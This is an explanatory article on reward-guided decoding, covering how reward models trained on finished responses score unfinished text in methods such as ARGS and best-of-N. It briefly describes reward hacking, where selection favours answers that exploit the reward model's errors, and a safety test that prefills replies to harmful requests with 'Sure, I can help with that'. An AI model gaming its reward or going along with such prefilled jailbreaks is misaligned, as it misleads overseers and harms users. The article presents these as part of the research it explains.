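# Scoring unfinished text with reward models trained on complete responses

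## What is a reward model, and why score unfinished text with one?

Reward-guided decoding methods steer what a language model writes without changing the model itself. A second model, the reward model, scores candidate pieces of text, and the decoding procedure favours those with high scores. Many of these methods score a response long before it is complete, but their reward models are generally trained only on finished responses. Published measurements conflict on how informative these scores are halfway through a response.

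### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) writes this distribution as p(· | X, Y¹…Yᵏ), where X is the prompt and Y¹ to Yᵏ are the tokens so far. The decoding procedure picks the next token, either the most probable or a random draw, and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model outputs a special end-of-sequence token.

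A prefix is the text from the first token up to some point before the end. Ordinary decoding never revises a prefix. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step, so a bad opening affects everything after it.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Reward modelling starts from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. A common source of these judgements is HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each example contains a prompt and two responses, and crowd workers marked which response they preferred. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) used the dataset's 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples in *ARGS*, a paper on steering text token by token.

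To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal state into a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a default design in which the layer reads the internal state at the last token of the response, often the end-of-sequence token. Each response y to a prompt x gets one number, the reward r(x, y).

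The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and if the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

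Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss. A score of 2 can therefore be judged good or bad only by comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further and argue that if people only ever observe comparisons, it is unclear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering of responses.

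Reward models make mistakes even on complete responses, which they are trained to score. The reward model in *ARGS* picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs, so it misjudged about one pair in four. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models of several sizes on a different dataset, and their accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 83.9% to 93.5%. These figures are not comparable with the *ARGS* figure because the datasets differ.

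Researchers use the term "outcome reward model" in different ways. Lambert uses it only for a model that predicts, at every token, whether an answer will turn out to be correct. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply it to any model built to score complete responses, including the preference-trained kind just described. The wider sense is the useful one for decoding. A process reward model, by contrast, learns to score intermediate steps.

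### What the steering is for

High reward is not the whole aim. A decoder that chased reward alone could drift into text that the reward model happens to overrate and that no sensible language model would write. The usual objective therefore has a second term, which penalises distance from the frozen language model, called the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the distribution over responses that the method produces, and π_ref is the reference model's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π shifts towards responses that are improbable under π_ref. A larger β gives reward more weight relative to the divergence.

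This problem has an exact solution, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. Substitute the formula for π* into the objective and collect the logarithms, and the objective becomes (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. (Lambert attaches β to the penalty instead, so his formula has exp(r/β) and a large β means less steering.)

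In a toy case with only two possible responses, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and their rewards are again 2 and 1. The target raises A's probability to about 0.40 when β = 1 and 0.83 when β = 3, and leaves it at 0.2 when β = 0. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change these probabilities, because dividing by Z(x) cancels the constant.

For a real prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ responses of a hundred tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) therefore describes sampling from the target π* as intractable for anything longer than one token. The common remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the language model's weights by reinforcement learning until its output approximates π*. Decoding methods leave the weights unchanged and approximate π*,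 or at least search for its high-reward responses, during generation.

### Best-of-N

The simplest such method, best-of-N, scores only complete responses. It generates N responses to a prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Scoring is less demanding than generation because, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward model needs a single pass over a full response, whereas the language model has to generate the response token by token.

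Generating N responses to keep one takes a lot of computation. With N = 64 and responses of 256 tokens, the model generates 16,384 tokens to deliver 256. A modest N also helps little when good answers are rare. If one response in a hundred is good enough, 16 tries will include one about 15% of the time, and 128 tries about 72% of the time. Sun and colleagues put practical values of N between 4 and 128, but cite work suggesting that 1,000 to 60,000 may be necessary to compete with the best fine-tuning, a range that would take dozens or even hundreds of accelerator chips. They add that waiting time barely grows with N, because the responses can run in parallel, whereas Xie and colleagues consider the latency prohibitive. Both can be right, because waiting time stays flat only with enough hardware to run all the responses at once.

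Best-of-N does have respectable theory behind it. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that the method asymptotically optimises the penalised objective above. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N, with N properly tuned, is optimal for win-rate, which is how often a judge prefers its output to a comparison response. They assume that the reward model ranks typical pairs of responses from the reference model nearly correctly.

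Even on finished text, a higher reward score doesn't prove that a response is better. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested best-of-N with three reference models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. As N grew, the reward score kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, so tuning N matters. A larger pool contains more good answers, but also more answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Selecting those answers is known as reward hacking.

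### Why not wait until the end?

Advocates of scoring during generation often cite the cost of fine-tuning. Rashid and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is too expensive for many users, while a reward model can be much smaller than the language model it steers. One published reward model can also guide any number of language models. Khanov and colleagues stress that changing the reward model is faster with guided decoding, which only requires loading a different file, than with reinforcement learning, which requires a new training run.

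Best-of-N has all of these advantages over fine-tuning too, but early scoring also makes it possible to correct a response before it is complete. If the first sentence of a reply agrees to help with a burglary, best-of-N still generates the remaining paragraphs before discarding the reply, and all N replies may have gone wrong in their first sentence. A method that scores the opening can drop it and use the computation on a better one.

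Generating a 256-token response in sixteen blocks, with four candidates for each block, takes 1,024 tokens, the same as best-of-4. But keeping the best candidate for each block allows sixteen choices instead of one. If the scores are trustworthy, the extra choices should produce a better response without generating more tokens.

A standard reward model estimates what Lambert sums up as "How good is this whole answer?" Both the annotators and the loss compared whole answers during training. Nikulkov notes that the standard loss uses only the output at the final token and discards all earlier outputs. A programmer can still pass in half a response, because the software accepts any string of tokens and returns a number, the prefix score. But that score may not be trustworthy, because the model wasn't trained on partial responses, a problem Xie and colleagues call a granularity mismatch.

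For example, someone might ask for the capital of Australia, and the text so far might read "Many people think it is Sydney". This is a bad finished answer because it misleads the reader and never names the capital, but it is a fine start to "Many people think it is Sydney, but it is Canberra". A decoder needs a score that reflects where the text is likely to lead. Training on finished answers taught the model to score the text as it stands, if it taught the model anything about such fragments. The score may still be useful, because half an answer has a good deal in common with a whole one and neural networks often cope with inputs unlike their training data. But the training procedure doesn't ensure that they cope here, so this has to be measured.

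### Token, block, sentence, response

Most of these methods use the same loop, which Xie and colleagues describe in general form. The language model generates several candidate segments, the reward model scores them, the decoder appends the best one to the existing text, and the loop repeats. The methods differ in segment length. The reward model normally takes the prompt and the entire prefix as input, including the new segment, so segment length determines how often scoring happens and how little text the earliest scores are based on.

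At one extreme, the segment is the whole response and the loop runs once. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this is best-of-N. On 1,024 HH prompts, the same paper found that choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block beat choosing among sixteen whole 256-token responses, as measured by the lowest reward across several objectives. However, the scorers were value functions, which learn to predict eventual reward from a prefix. The result therefore supports early selection with a suitable scorer, but does not show what happens with an ordinary reward model.

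Blockwise selection also shortens the user's wait. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) finds that it has about the same throughput as whole-response selection for an equal number of candidates, but lets a user start reading after the first block.

Fixed blocks end after a set number of tokens, even if that is in the middle of a word. According to *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), such a cut can lower the score of the better candidate, because the reward also depends on how well-formed the text is. Ending segments at sentences or paragraphs avoids this. In mathematics experiments, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reached 79.9% accuracy when scoring at blank lines between reasoning steps, 77.2% with blocks of 128 tokens, and 73.0% with blocks of 64. Scoring every 64 tokens gave lower accuracy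 than scoring every 128, even though the experiments used a process reward model, whose training covers intermediate steps. However, a response can still be incomplete at the end of a sentence, and the Sydney sentence would mislead just as much with a full stop after it.

At the other extreme, the segment is a single token. With ten candidates at each position, a 256-token response needs 2,560 scores, compared with 64 for the blockwise scheme above and four for best-of-4. The candidates at each step differ only in their last token, and the earliest scores are based on a word or less. *ARGS* scores candidates this way, using a reward model trained on complete responses.

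## How does ARGS use a complete-response reward model at every token?

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) steers text token by token. Researchers had done this before, but Khanov and colleagues scored the text with an ordinary preference reward model, the kind developers already trained for reinforcement learning. Anyone who had such a model could start steering with it immediately.

### One step of the algorithm

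At each step ARGS keeps the language model's k most likely next tokens as candidates. It appends each candidate to the text so far, which gives k prefixes that are identical except for their last token. The reward model scores each prefix together with the prompt. ARGS then gives every candidate v a combined score:

s(v) = log π_ref(v | x, y) + w · r(x, [y, v])

Here x is the prompt, y is the text so far, [y, v] is that text with candidate v added, and w is a weight that the user sets. The greedy version of ARGS picks the candidate with the highest combined score s(v). The stochastic version samples a candidate with probability proportional to exp(s(v)/τ), so a lower temperature τ favours high scores more strongly. ARGS then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. If w is zero, the greedy version is ordinary greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

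Suppose there are three candidates:

| Token | Log-probability | Prefix score | Combined score, w = 1.5 | Combined score, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.9 | −0.15 | 1.20 |
| C | −2.2 | 1.1 | −0.55 | 1.10 |

With w = 1.5, ARGS selects A, the language model's most probable token, by a narrow margin. With w = 3, it selects B. The switch happens at w = 1.67, where B's advantage of 0.6 in prefix score, multiplied by w, offsets its deficit of 1.0 in log-probability. C has the highest prefix score, but ARGS selects it only if w exceeds 3.5. In the stochastic version, the probabilities shift more gradually. At a temperature of 0.7, A, B and C have probabilities of about 75%, 18% and 7% without the reward, and 42%, 37% and 21% with w = 1.5.

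Only differences between the candidates' scores affect the choice, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Later papers write the first term differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses log-probabilities, as above. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes ARGS as adding the reward to the raw logits, the numbers that a language model computes before converting them to probabilities. Both versions lead to the same choice because, at any one step, logits and log-probabilities differ by the same amount for every token.

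Some faults in a reward model don't affect ARGS, because it compares candidates with the same prompt and the same length. The arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves in the scores for each prompt cancels out, as does a general tendency to give longer text higher scores. The remaining difference is the effect of a single token on the score of a fragment. The reward model learned from pairs of whole responses, which can differ from their first word to their last, and annotators weren't asked whether "The capital" or "The city" was the better opening.

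When the end-of-sequence token is among the candidates, ARGS compares one finished response with several unfinished ones. A reward model that generally underrates unfinished responses would then tend to end the response too early, and one that overrates them would tend to make it too long.

The scale of the scores matters, but their offset does not. Doubling every prefix score has the same effect as doubling w, so a weight that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another. Khanov and colleagues used w = 1.5 with one family of models and w = 2 with another, while Lin and Zhang settled on 0.5 for most tasks and 1.0 for one, but the larger weights don't necessarily mean stronger steering.

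### 1,280 scores for a short reply

With ten candidates per step, ARGS needs 1,280 reward-model scorings to generate a 128-token reply, while best-of-10 needs ten. With 40 candidates per step, ARGS needs 5,120.

But each scoring can take little computation, because the candidates share all their text except the last token. A reward model that stores its intermediate results for the shared text has to process only one new token per candidate. Khanov and colleagues estimate that the total work for a text of m tokens then grows in proportion to k·m², compared with m² for ordinary decoding. In practice the slowdown can be much smaller than a factor of k. With a language model of 2.7 billion parameters and k = 10, they found that generation time increased "only by 1.9 times" over greedy decoding. The reward models in those experiments had at most 350 million parameters. Khanov and colleagues note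 that scoring the candidates in parallel would save more time.

The time comparison is less favourable to ARGS when the reward model is as large as the language model. Lin and Zhang paired two 8-billion-parameter models and used k = 25. ARGS took 212 minutes to answer 100 prompts from HH-RLHF, or about two minutes per prompt, while best-of-64 took 201 minutes. On longer answers to exam questions, ARGS was faster than best-of-64 on one benchmark and slower on another. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only 14 seconds per prompt for ARGS, also with 8-billion-parameter reward models, so implementation and hardware evidently matter a great deal. Still, early scoring does not always save time over best-of-N, because scoring every token can take as long as generating dozens of complete replies.

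### The original experiments

Khanov and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it for one pass over the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. They then trained the reward model from this version, reaching 74.58% validation accuracy. For the main tests, they used w = 1.5 and k = 10, the settings that gave the highest average reward on validation data. They limited replies to 128 tokens.

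The headline result was an average reward 19.56% higher than that of greedy decoding, though the averages listed in the paper, 5.73 for greedy decoding and 6.87 for ARGS, give 19.9%. A percentage is a poor measure here, because adding 100 to every score would shrink the gain to about 1% without changing any predicted preference. The difference of 1.14 points is more meaningful. If two responses to the same prompt differed by that much, the reward model would predict a 76% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

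In the same list, greedy decoding from LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning averaged 3.98. ARGS raised this to 5.03, less than the 5.73 that the single pass of fine-tuning on preferred responses achieved without any steering.

The same reward model guided the decoding and scored the finished replies for these averages. A higher average therefore shows that ARGS found text that this model scores higher, but given the model's error rate, that text may not be better. The result does suggest that the model's scores for fragments during decoding were not pure noise, since following noise would not be expected to raise the scores of finished replies.

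A second set of experiments partly avoids the problem. Khanov and colleagues trained smaller models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using reward models of 125 million and 350 million parameters. They scored all the results with the larger reward model, including those from runs guided by the smaller one, and ARGS scored higher than greedy decoding in every combination. However, both reward models were trained on the same dataset, so they may well share some errors.

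As an outside judge, GPT-4 rated pairs of replies to 300 randomly chosen HH-RLHF prompts. ARGS won or tied in 64.33% of cases against greedy decoding and 54.33% against top-k sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. Both figures count ties in favour of ARGS, so it would score above 50% against an equally good method. If GPT-4 had called about 9% of the pairs ties, 54.33% would mean no advantage. A sample of 300 also leaves a margin of error of between five and six percentage points. The evidence that GPT-4 preferred ARGS is therefore fairly good for the comparison with greedy decoding but weak for the one with top-k sampling.

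Greedy decoding was also a weak baseline because it tends to repeat itself. In one published example, a user wants help with a Christmas light show, and the greedy reply repeatedly asks how many strings of lights the user wants to connect, while ARGS gives a short plan. But ARGS did not always avoid repetition. When a user asks about winter gloves, it recommends leather, then writes a series of sentences that nearly all begin "They are also", and it calls the gloves durable three times. This repetition would be expected if each new compliment slightly raised the prefix score, although one example cannot establish that.

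As w increased, the average reward for finished replies rose to a peak and then fell. The same reward model scored the fragments during decoding and the finished replies afterwards, so a gap between its scores and human preferences cannot explain the fall. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a high w favours short-term rewards and makes the whole response less coherent. Favouring tokens that score well now over tokens that lead to a better finished response is known as myopia. A large w also lets the reward outweigh the language model's probabilities, which favour fluent text, and this could make the text incoherent by itself. But if the scores for fragments had reflected where the text was heading, they would have counted against the tokens that led to incoherent replies.

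### The same rule with other scorers

Later researchers kept the sum but often changed the reward in its second term. Chittepu and colleagues present the rule as the general form of token-level guidance and argue that methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the reward. *SyRuP* (2026), which aims to make models follow their developers' instructions more closely, also reranks the k most likely tokens by adding a weighted reward, but its reward comes from a component trained to judge single tokens. It also adds a third term, which measures how much the instructions shift the language model's own preferences. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a reward model that is a next-token predictor, so each step needs only one pass through it instead of one per candidate. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) presents GenARM,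 an earlier reward model of this type, as a response to the reliance on reward models trained only on complete responses.

Other methods resemble ARGS in name or form but do not score fragments. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) adds a reward term to the logits of a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in gradually. Before computing the reward, the method fills every remaining blank with a quick guess, so the reward model always receives a full-length text. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also calls its method reward-guided decoding, but that method repeatedly rewrites the end of a complete response and uses the reward to decide whether to keep each new version.

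### Unmodified reward models in 2026

Several papers from 2026 still run ARGS in its original form, mostly as a baseline. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) runs it with a reward weight of 0.1. This weight comes from DPO, a fine-tuning method that derives a reward by comparing the probabilities of a tuned and an untuned language model. This suggests that the baseline uses a derived reward rather than a separate reward model.

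Wang, Lin and colleagues used ARGS with two public reward models from the Skywork series, while acknowledging that reward models learn to score complete responses. ARGS raised the average reward for both language models they tested on both datasets, in one case from −0.24 to 1.87. As in the original paper, they measured this reward with the same reward model that guided the generation. Their own method keeps the ARGS rule but first passes each reward score through an S-shaped curve, centred on a threshold estimated from ten sampled responses to the prompt. This raised the average reward further in all four cases, and GPT-4 rated the new version at least as good as plain ARGS in 59% to 75% of comparisons.

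*REAR* (2026) uses a Skywork reward model only for best-of-N, not for tree search, on the grounds that external reward models typically don't reliably score partial continuations.

Lin and Zhang provide a better test because they measured the results with something other than the reward model that guided the text. They ran greedy ARGS with a Skywork reward model on an 8-billion-parameter language model, and with a weaker reward model on a 3-billion-parameter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness. They also used ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice exams with known answers. To test safety, they gave the models harmful requests, started each reply with "Sure, I can help with that", and used a separate classifier to decide whether the rest was unsafe.

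| Test | Language model | No steering | ARGS | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating | 8B | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 |
| Helpfulness rating | 3B | 7.66 | 8.09 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 8B | 84.0% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 3B | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 8B | 44.1% | 51.4% | 52.5% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 3B | 39.5% | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 8B | 54.0% | 43.1% | 34.3% |
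| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 3B | 67.8% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

ARGS improved on the unsteered model in seven of the eight rows. The larger model's gains in exam accuracy are hard to dismiss, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the reward model's score. A strong reward model trained on complete responses can evidently give useful guidance at every token. But best-of-64, which needs no prefix scores, did better than ARGS in seven of the eight rows, and the two methods took about the same time with the larger model on the HH-RLHF prompts. With the weaker pair of models, steering lowered accuracy on the harder exam. The exam tests used only 100 questions for ARC-Challenge and 210 for MMLU-Pro, so the smaller differences in accuracy may not mean much.

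ARGS did worse in a test by Chittepu and colleagues. They trained Bradley-Terry models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness, and ran ARGS with the helpfulness score minus a multiple of the harm score. They then used two published scoring models to rate the replies to 1,024 prompts. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ARGS made the replies less harmful but also less helpful than those of the unsteered model. They attribute this to scoring prefixes with a reward model trained on full responses. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two other token-level methods they tested used scorers trained on prefixes and also fell below the unsteered model on this measure of helpfulness.

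## What should the score of an unfinished response mean?

ARGS ranks candidate tokens using a reward model trained to score only finished responses. To judge the scores it gives unfinished responses, we need to know what the correct scores would be. If the decoder is meant to sample from the target distribution π*, which balances reward against distance from the reference model, the definition of π* determines the correct scores.

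### From whole responses to the next token

The target assigns a probability to each whole response:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

A decoder needs probabilities for the next token instead. Let p be a prefix. Under the target, the probability that a response begins with p is the sum of π*(y | x) over all responses that begin with p. The reference probability of each such response is π_ref(p | x) multiplied by the probability that the reference model continues p in that particular way. Taking out the shared factor leaves an average:

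π*(p | x) = π_ref(p | x) · E[exp(β · r) | p] / Z(x)

Here E averages over the continuations that the reference model would write after p, and r is the reward of the completed text. Now define

V(p) = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · r) | p]

so that the average equals exp(β · V(p)). The probability of the next token v is the probability of the longer prefix [p, v] divided by the probability of p:

π*(v | x, p) = π_ref(v | x, p) · exp(β · V([p, v])) / exp(β · V(p))

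Z(x) has cancelled, and the denominator is the same for every candidate. The rule is therefore to multiply each token's reference probability by exp(β · V) and rescale the results to sum to one.

Researchers call V the soft value. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule and shows that V can also be computed backwards. For a finished response, V is the reward. One token earlier, exp(β · V) is the average of exp(β · r) over the possible last tokens. Repeating this step gives V at each earlier token, back to the start. *PITA* (2025) uses the same kind of backward induction to prove that the rule is optimal for the penalised objective.

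In log form, the rule adds β · V to the log-probability of each token. ARGS has the same form, with the weight w in place of β and the prefix score in place of V. The stochastic version of ARGS, run at a temperature of 1 over the whole vocabulary, would sample from π* if its prefix scores equalled V. An ordinary reward model supplies V only for the end-of-sequence token, because that token completes the response. For every other candidate, the rule needs the soft value of an unfinished text.

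### Too many continuations

Rescaling the probabilities is easy because it takes only one sum over the vocabulary, but computing V exactly is hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only ten tokens left to write, a prefix has about 10⁴⁷ continuations, and the reward model would have to score each completed text. Every candidate token needs its own sum. Rashid and colleagues write the next-token probability as a ratio of two such sums, and the number of terms in each grows exponentially with the length of the response.

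Computing the soft value presents the same obstacle as computing Z(x), since the soft value of an empty response is (1/β) · log Z(x). Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe this as a general difficulty with distributions defined through an exponentiated score. Practical methods either estimate the value from a sample of continuations or train a model to predict it.

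### Two tokens, four targets

Some decoding methods target a quantity other than the soft value. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B equal probability, and β = 1. After A, the reference model's completion gets a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. After B, the reward is always 1. A might begin an ambitious solution that usually fails, while B might begin a safe but vague answer.

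| What the score measures | A | B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean final reward | 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Soft value | 1.57 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Reward of the best completion | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Chance that the completed text is preferred | 39% | 61% | 0.39 |

The last column shows the result of replacing V with each score in the sampling rule. The bottom row uses scores whose difference gives 39% under the Bradley-Terry model. The soft value of A is log(0.2 · e³ + 0.8 · e⁰), or 1.57. A has the higher soft value and the better best completion, while B has the higher mean and the higher chance of being preferred. All four scores are exact, so better measurement would not settle the disagreement.

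**Mean final reward.** *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* defines the value of a prefix as the average reward that the reference model would earn by finishing it. The paper proves that guidance by this mean is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time and penalizes divergence from the reference model at that token. In effect, the objective assumes that the decoder steers one token and the reference model writes the rest. The paper notes that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. Still, papers commonly describe the value as a mean. For example, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes its guiding value as the expected future reward after a token.

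*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the mean can mislead a decoder that keeps steering. In its example, one branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.05. As β grows, a decoder guided by the mean settles on the first branch. A decoder guided by the soft value settles on the second and then picks the path that earns 1, because it can keep steering within that branch.

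They also compared the two kinds of guidance on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, using two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The soft value gave higher accuracy in all four cases, by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and diverged less than half as much from the reference model. Their method also trains the scorer differently from earlier mean-based methods, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap.

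The pattern makes sense, though. In these tests a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is the chance of success. The soft value rises with that chance, so the two scores always agree on which token is better, but they differ in how strongly they favor it. At β = 10, the setting Zhou and colleagues normally used, the soft value gives a token with a 50% chance of success twice the weight of one with a 25% chance, while the mean gives it twelve times the weight.

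In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose scoring a prefix by the highest reward that any completion of it could earn. In their example, the reference model's completions of one prefix earn 6 or −6 equally often, while its completions of another always earn 4. The mean rewards are 0 and 4, so scoring by the mean favours the second prefix, even though only the first can lead to the response with a reward of 6. They argue that the value of a prefix shouldn't depend on the reference model, since steering is supposed to improve that model.

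That objection to the mean is fair, but it doesn't apply to the soft value, which at β = 1 is about 5.3 for the first prefix and 4 for the second. Scoring a prefix by its best completion also ignores the reference model, which can hide the difference between good and bad openings. A continuation can rescue almost any bad opening, for instance by apologising and starting again, so the best completions of good and bad openings may get nearly the same reward. If a prefix has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a reward of 3 and otherwise gets 0, its best completion scores 3, while its soft value at β = 1 is about 0.00002. The best completion is a sensible target for someone who wants the highest reward however improbable the text, and who can steer precisely enough to reach it.

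Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the soft value lies between the mean reward of the completions and the reward of the best one. It approaches the mean as β falls towards zero and the best as β grows. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) In the two-token example, the soft value of A is 0.68 at β = 0.1 and 2.84 at β = 10, and it overtakes B's value of 1 at β ≈ 0.45. So two people who accept the soft value can disagree about which token is better if they choose different values of β.

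Yuan and colleagues suggest that a score between the two bounds could be more accurate than either, because the best completion overestimates a prefix's value and the mean of a weak model's attempts underestimates it. But falling between the bounds isn't by itself evidence that a score is accurate. The better argument for the soft value is that it reproduces π* exactly, though this matters only if the goal is to obtain π*.

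**The chance of being preferred.** A score can also express how often people would prefer the completion of one prefix to the completion of another. When A's completion scores 3, the Bradley-Terry model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred to B's. When it scores 0, the chance is 27%. Weighting these chances by the probabilities of A's two completions, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 39%. In their earlier paper on tokenwise guidance, Rashid and colleagues prove that a particular way of training on prefixes would give scores this meaning with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. In that result, the completions come from the preference dataset rather than the reference model.

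This target depends little on how good a winning response is. If A's successes scored 10 instead of 3, A's mean would rise from 0.6 to 2, but its chance of being preferred would rise only to about 42%. The target can also produce circular preferences. Suppose completions of opening X score 20, 40 or 90 with equal probability, those of Y score 10, 60 or 80, and those of Z score 30, 50 or 70. X then beats Y in about five cases out of nine, Y beats Z equally often, and Z beats X equally often. Giving each opening a single score cannot reproduce all three results.

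### Quality and promise

All four targets concern what comes after the prefix, not how good the prefix is as a piece of text. Nikulkov notes that the mean captures the expected outcome and "not intrinsic prefix quality".

An unfinished response can have low quality but high promise, or the reverse. The Sydney opening has low quality but high promise if the model usually goes on to name Canberra. "Sure, I can help with that" is polite and harmless in itself, but it is an unpromising start to a reply about burglary. In mathematics, a model may make a mistake that it usually corrects two lines later, or take a correct step in an approach that won't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues report that some researchers reward a step in mathematical reasoning for being correct, while others reward it for the outcome expected after it.

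Measuring the quality of the text so far is useful to a teacher checking each line of a proof, or when a user may stop reading halfway. But a decoder that aims at π* needs to measure promise, which is how good the finished response is likely to be. The two are related, because an insult in the first sentence will still be there at the end. A score that measures only quality can therefore carry some information about the finished response. How much depends on how often later text repairs, explains or spoils what came before.

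### Myopia

Now suppose an ordinary reward model scores prefix A at −0.5 and prefix B at 0.8, perhaps because the ambitious solution looks clumsy until its answer appears, while the vague one reads smoothly from the start. The sampling rule then gives A a weight of e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and B a weight of e^(0.8), or 2.23. The decoder therefore chooses A with a probability of about 0.21, compared with 0.64 under the target distribution.

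This is myopia, the preference for short-term reward that Khanov and colleagues suspected in ARGS. If the two scores were random noise, the choice would be just as bad, but it would not be short-sighted. Choosing B for its higher mean is not myopic either, because that choice takes the finished response into account, assuming the reference model will complete it without help.

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor results of earlier decoding methods to their reliance on short-term rewards. In one example, a user asks for JavaScript code to convert the number 31 to binary. ARGS, one of the earlier methods, instead writes a numbered list of conversion tasks, such as converting 255 to binary, and never writes any code. Each new item looks like a reasonable continuation of the list, so a focus on short-term rewards would explain the failure. But one example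 chosen to illustrate a rival method is weak evidence, and a poorly chosen reward weight could have produced the same text.

### Three causes of error

A decoder can miss the target because its scores are wrong, because they correctly measure something else, or because it always takes the highest-scoring token. The two-token example can show how much each mistake lowers the objective, which is the average reward minus the divergence from the reference model. Suppose the token after A completes the response, so that the reward model scores a finished text at that point and no further error is possible.

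| How the decoder chooses | Average reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Sampling with exact soft values | 1.96 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| Sampling with the misleading scores | 1.32 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Sampling with exact means | 1.60 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| Always taking the top token, with exact soft values | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 |

Sampling with exact soft values gives the highest possible objective. Steering with the misleading scores loses much of the benefit but still does better than no steering, because the decoder can steer accurately after A. More accurate scoring would recover this loss, but it would not help the decoder that uses exact means, because its scores are already accurate.

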